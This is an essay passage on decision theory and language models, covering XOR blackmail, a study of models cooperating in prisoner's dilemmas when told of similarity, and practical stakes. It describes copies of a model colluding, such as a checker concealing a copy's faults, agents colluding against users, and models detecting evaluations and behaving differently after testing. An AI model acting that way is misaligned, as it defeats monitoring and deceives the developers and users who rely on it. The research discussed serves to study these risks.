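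One of the 12 was a version of XOR blackmail, in which a company could pay $100 million or risk a scandal costing $150 million. Mythos refused to pay because paying would only be evidence that there was no scandal and wouldn't prevent one. It also recognised the problem, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and noted which answer seemed to be expected. This is good evidence that Mythos knows the literature, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with real money at stake or whether FDT is right, since it learned about these problems partly from people arguing for FDT.

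### Telling a model that the other player is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play games instead of asking for their opinions. Before a prisoner's dilemma, they told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

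Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, seven times in ten, then stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Many of them treated the score as the probability p that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs Critch used (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone), cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p. The models usually assumed that a player who didn't make the same choice would defect. Defecting then pays 1, and cooperation is better when p is above one half. If such a player instead does the opposite of whatever the model does,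 defecting has an expected payoff of p + 3(1 − p), and cooperation is better only when p is above three quarters. The scores at which the models switched between defecting and cooperating are broadly in line with these thresholds. Nearly all the reasoning was about the model's own payoff, with little concern for the other player.

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. Let b be the probability that the other player would switch strategies along with you. For two players, a shared strategy s is stable if, for every alternative s′,

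u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

Here u is a player's payoff, with its own strategy as the first argument and the other player's as the second. When b is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching alone. When b is 1, the only stable strategy is the one that gives the highest payoff when both players use it. When b is between 0 and 1, some games have no stable shared strategy. Kundu and colleagues use the definition to describe what the models do, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would reason this way.

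Most of the models relied too readily on the similarity score. The researchers told five of them that it came from comparing their answers on a particular set of questions, or from comparing random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified scores based on random sequences as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when such a score reached 100%. Anyone who can invent a similarity score may therefore be able to get a model to cooperate with a player who will defect.

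The researchers also gave the models real scores. They measured how often two models gave the same answers, or had each model read the other's answers and reasoning and estimate the similarity itself. The models then played for payoffs that averaged 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated:

| Questions used for comparison | Similarity measured by agreement | Similarity judged by the models |
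|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the last row, the models often gave different answers but still judged one another to be similar after reading the reasoning. They cooperated because of this mistake, and did well because most of the others made it too. They would do badly if they made it against a model like GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score.

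### Where the puzzles become practical

The clearest practical case is agents that run on the same model. Many companies use the same few models, so their agents will often deal with near-copies of themselves. These copies are rarely identical, since their instructions or surrounding software may differ. But to cooperate, an evidentialist with Critch's payoffs needs only a greater than 75% chance that the other agent will make the same choice.

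Cooperation between copies isn't always good for people. If a developer has one copy of a model check another's work, the checker may keep quiet about a fault because it takes reporting it as evidence that other copies would report its own. Anthropic gives this as a reason to study models' decision theories, since models that favour EDT might be harder to use as monitors of their own copies. A causalist checker would not reason this way, though it might have other reasons to stay silent. Kundu and colleagues likewise warn that similar agents might collude against their users.

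Safety testing also resembles Newcomb's problem. A developer runs a model in simulated situations and releases it if it behaves well, much as the predictor fills a box after simulating the agent. If the model can't tell whether a situation is simulated, Neal's argument gives even a causalist a reason to do what the tester wants. If it can tell, it can behave well in the test and differently afterwards, as Armstrong's version of FDT does to collect $1,001,000. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often suspected it was being evaluated and didn't always mention this in its reasoning. Testers therefore have a practical reason to use simulations that a model can't recognise.

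The theory of agents whose code others can read applies only partly to current AI agents. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it on a situation many times and see what it usually does. That may be enough to exploit a causalist, as the seller of boxes for a dollar does. Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code are further from practice. FairBot relies on proofs about the other program, and proving anything about a large neural network is far harder than running it.

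EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same action for most of what AI agents do, such as correcting a program or booking a flight, because no one's forecast of the agent's choice affects the outcome. No deployed agent faces Bomb's predictor or a bet on the laws of nature. Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that act on proofs about their own code, which language models don't do.

### Whether the theory has to come first

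Some people on LessWrong have argued that humanity must solve decision theory before it builds AI more capable than people, because an advanced agent with a mistaken theory could cause a catastrophe. The strongest support for this comes from commitment races, where an agent that binds itself or a successor to a bad demand can do lasting damage before anyone notices the error. An agent that foresees its own inconsistency may also rewrite itself in ways its makers didn't choose.

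However, people have already deployed agents without settling the theory, and these agents don't run on one. Waiting for a settled theory might also take forever, since philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969 and Skalse's recipe applies to any proposed solution. Cooper and colleagues hope partly for help from AI itself. They expect that once AI systems can do conceptual work as well as human experts, they may produce far more of it than people do unaided. It then matters how soon models acquire this skill compared with more dangerous skills.

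It is hard to leave the choice of theory to AI systems because they already favour some theories over others, and training can change which ones. If a model has learned to favour FDT from its training text, or CDT from its training games, its preference is not an independent check on either theory. People also cannot rely on an agent to correct a bad starting theory. An agent that began with CDT and then rewrote itself by CDT's standards would still two-box against any predictor who had studied it before the rewrite.

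The demand for a finished theory is hard to justify for an agent that does ordinary work under supervision, since its developer can retrain it when it chooses badly. The demand is easier to justify for agents that can make binding commitments or design their successors. But people could limit the commitments those agents may make, and they wouldn't first need to decide whether an agent should pay Omega.

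### Whether AI systems have found or checked new cases

All 21 cases in the previous section's table came from people, but AI systems have begun to help with related work. Kundu and colleagues say that a language model helped develop many of their theoretical results, which they then checked themselves. Models' scores on DTBench show that they can also work out what the established theories recommend in a given problem, so they could already check what a proposed counterexample claims those theories recommend.

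It is harder to test whether a model can judge if the recommendation is wrong, because experts disagree about the answer. Cooper and colleagues instead test how well models judge arguments. Epoch AI notes that people can often rate an argument's quality even when they dispute its conclusion. The test collection, LMCA, contains 560 short statements of a position, some of them about decision theory, and 1,461 objections to them. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, but others independently rated some of them and mostly agreed with her. A model scores well if its ratings are close to the human ones. In August 2026 the best models were well below the estimated ceiling, but scores had been rising steadily, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to approach it within about a year.

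The same collection can test whether models produce good objections. One model writes a new objection to a position, and another rates it after seeing how people rated the existing ones. Cooper and colleagues found these ratings fairly accurate. Models could invent decision problems and discard the weak ones in a similar way, but the second model would apply standards learned from human ratings. If people disagree about a case as they do about Newcomb's problem, the rating could show whether an argument was well made, but not whether to take one box.
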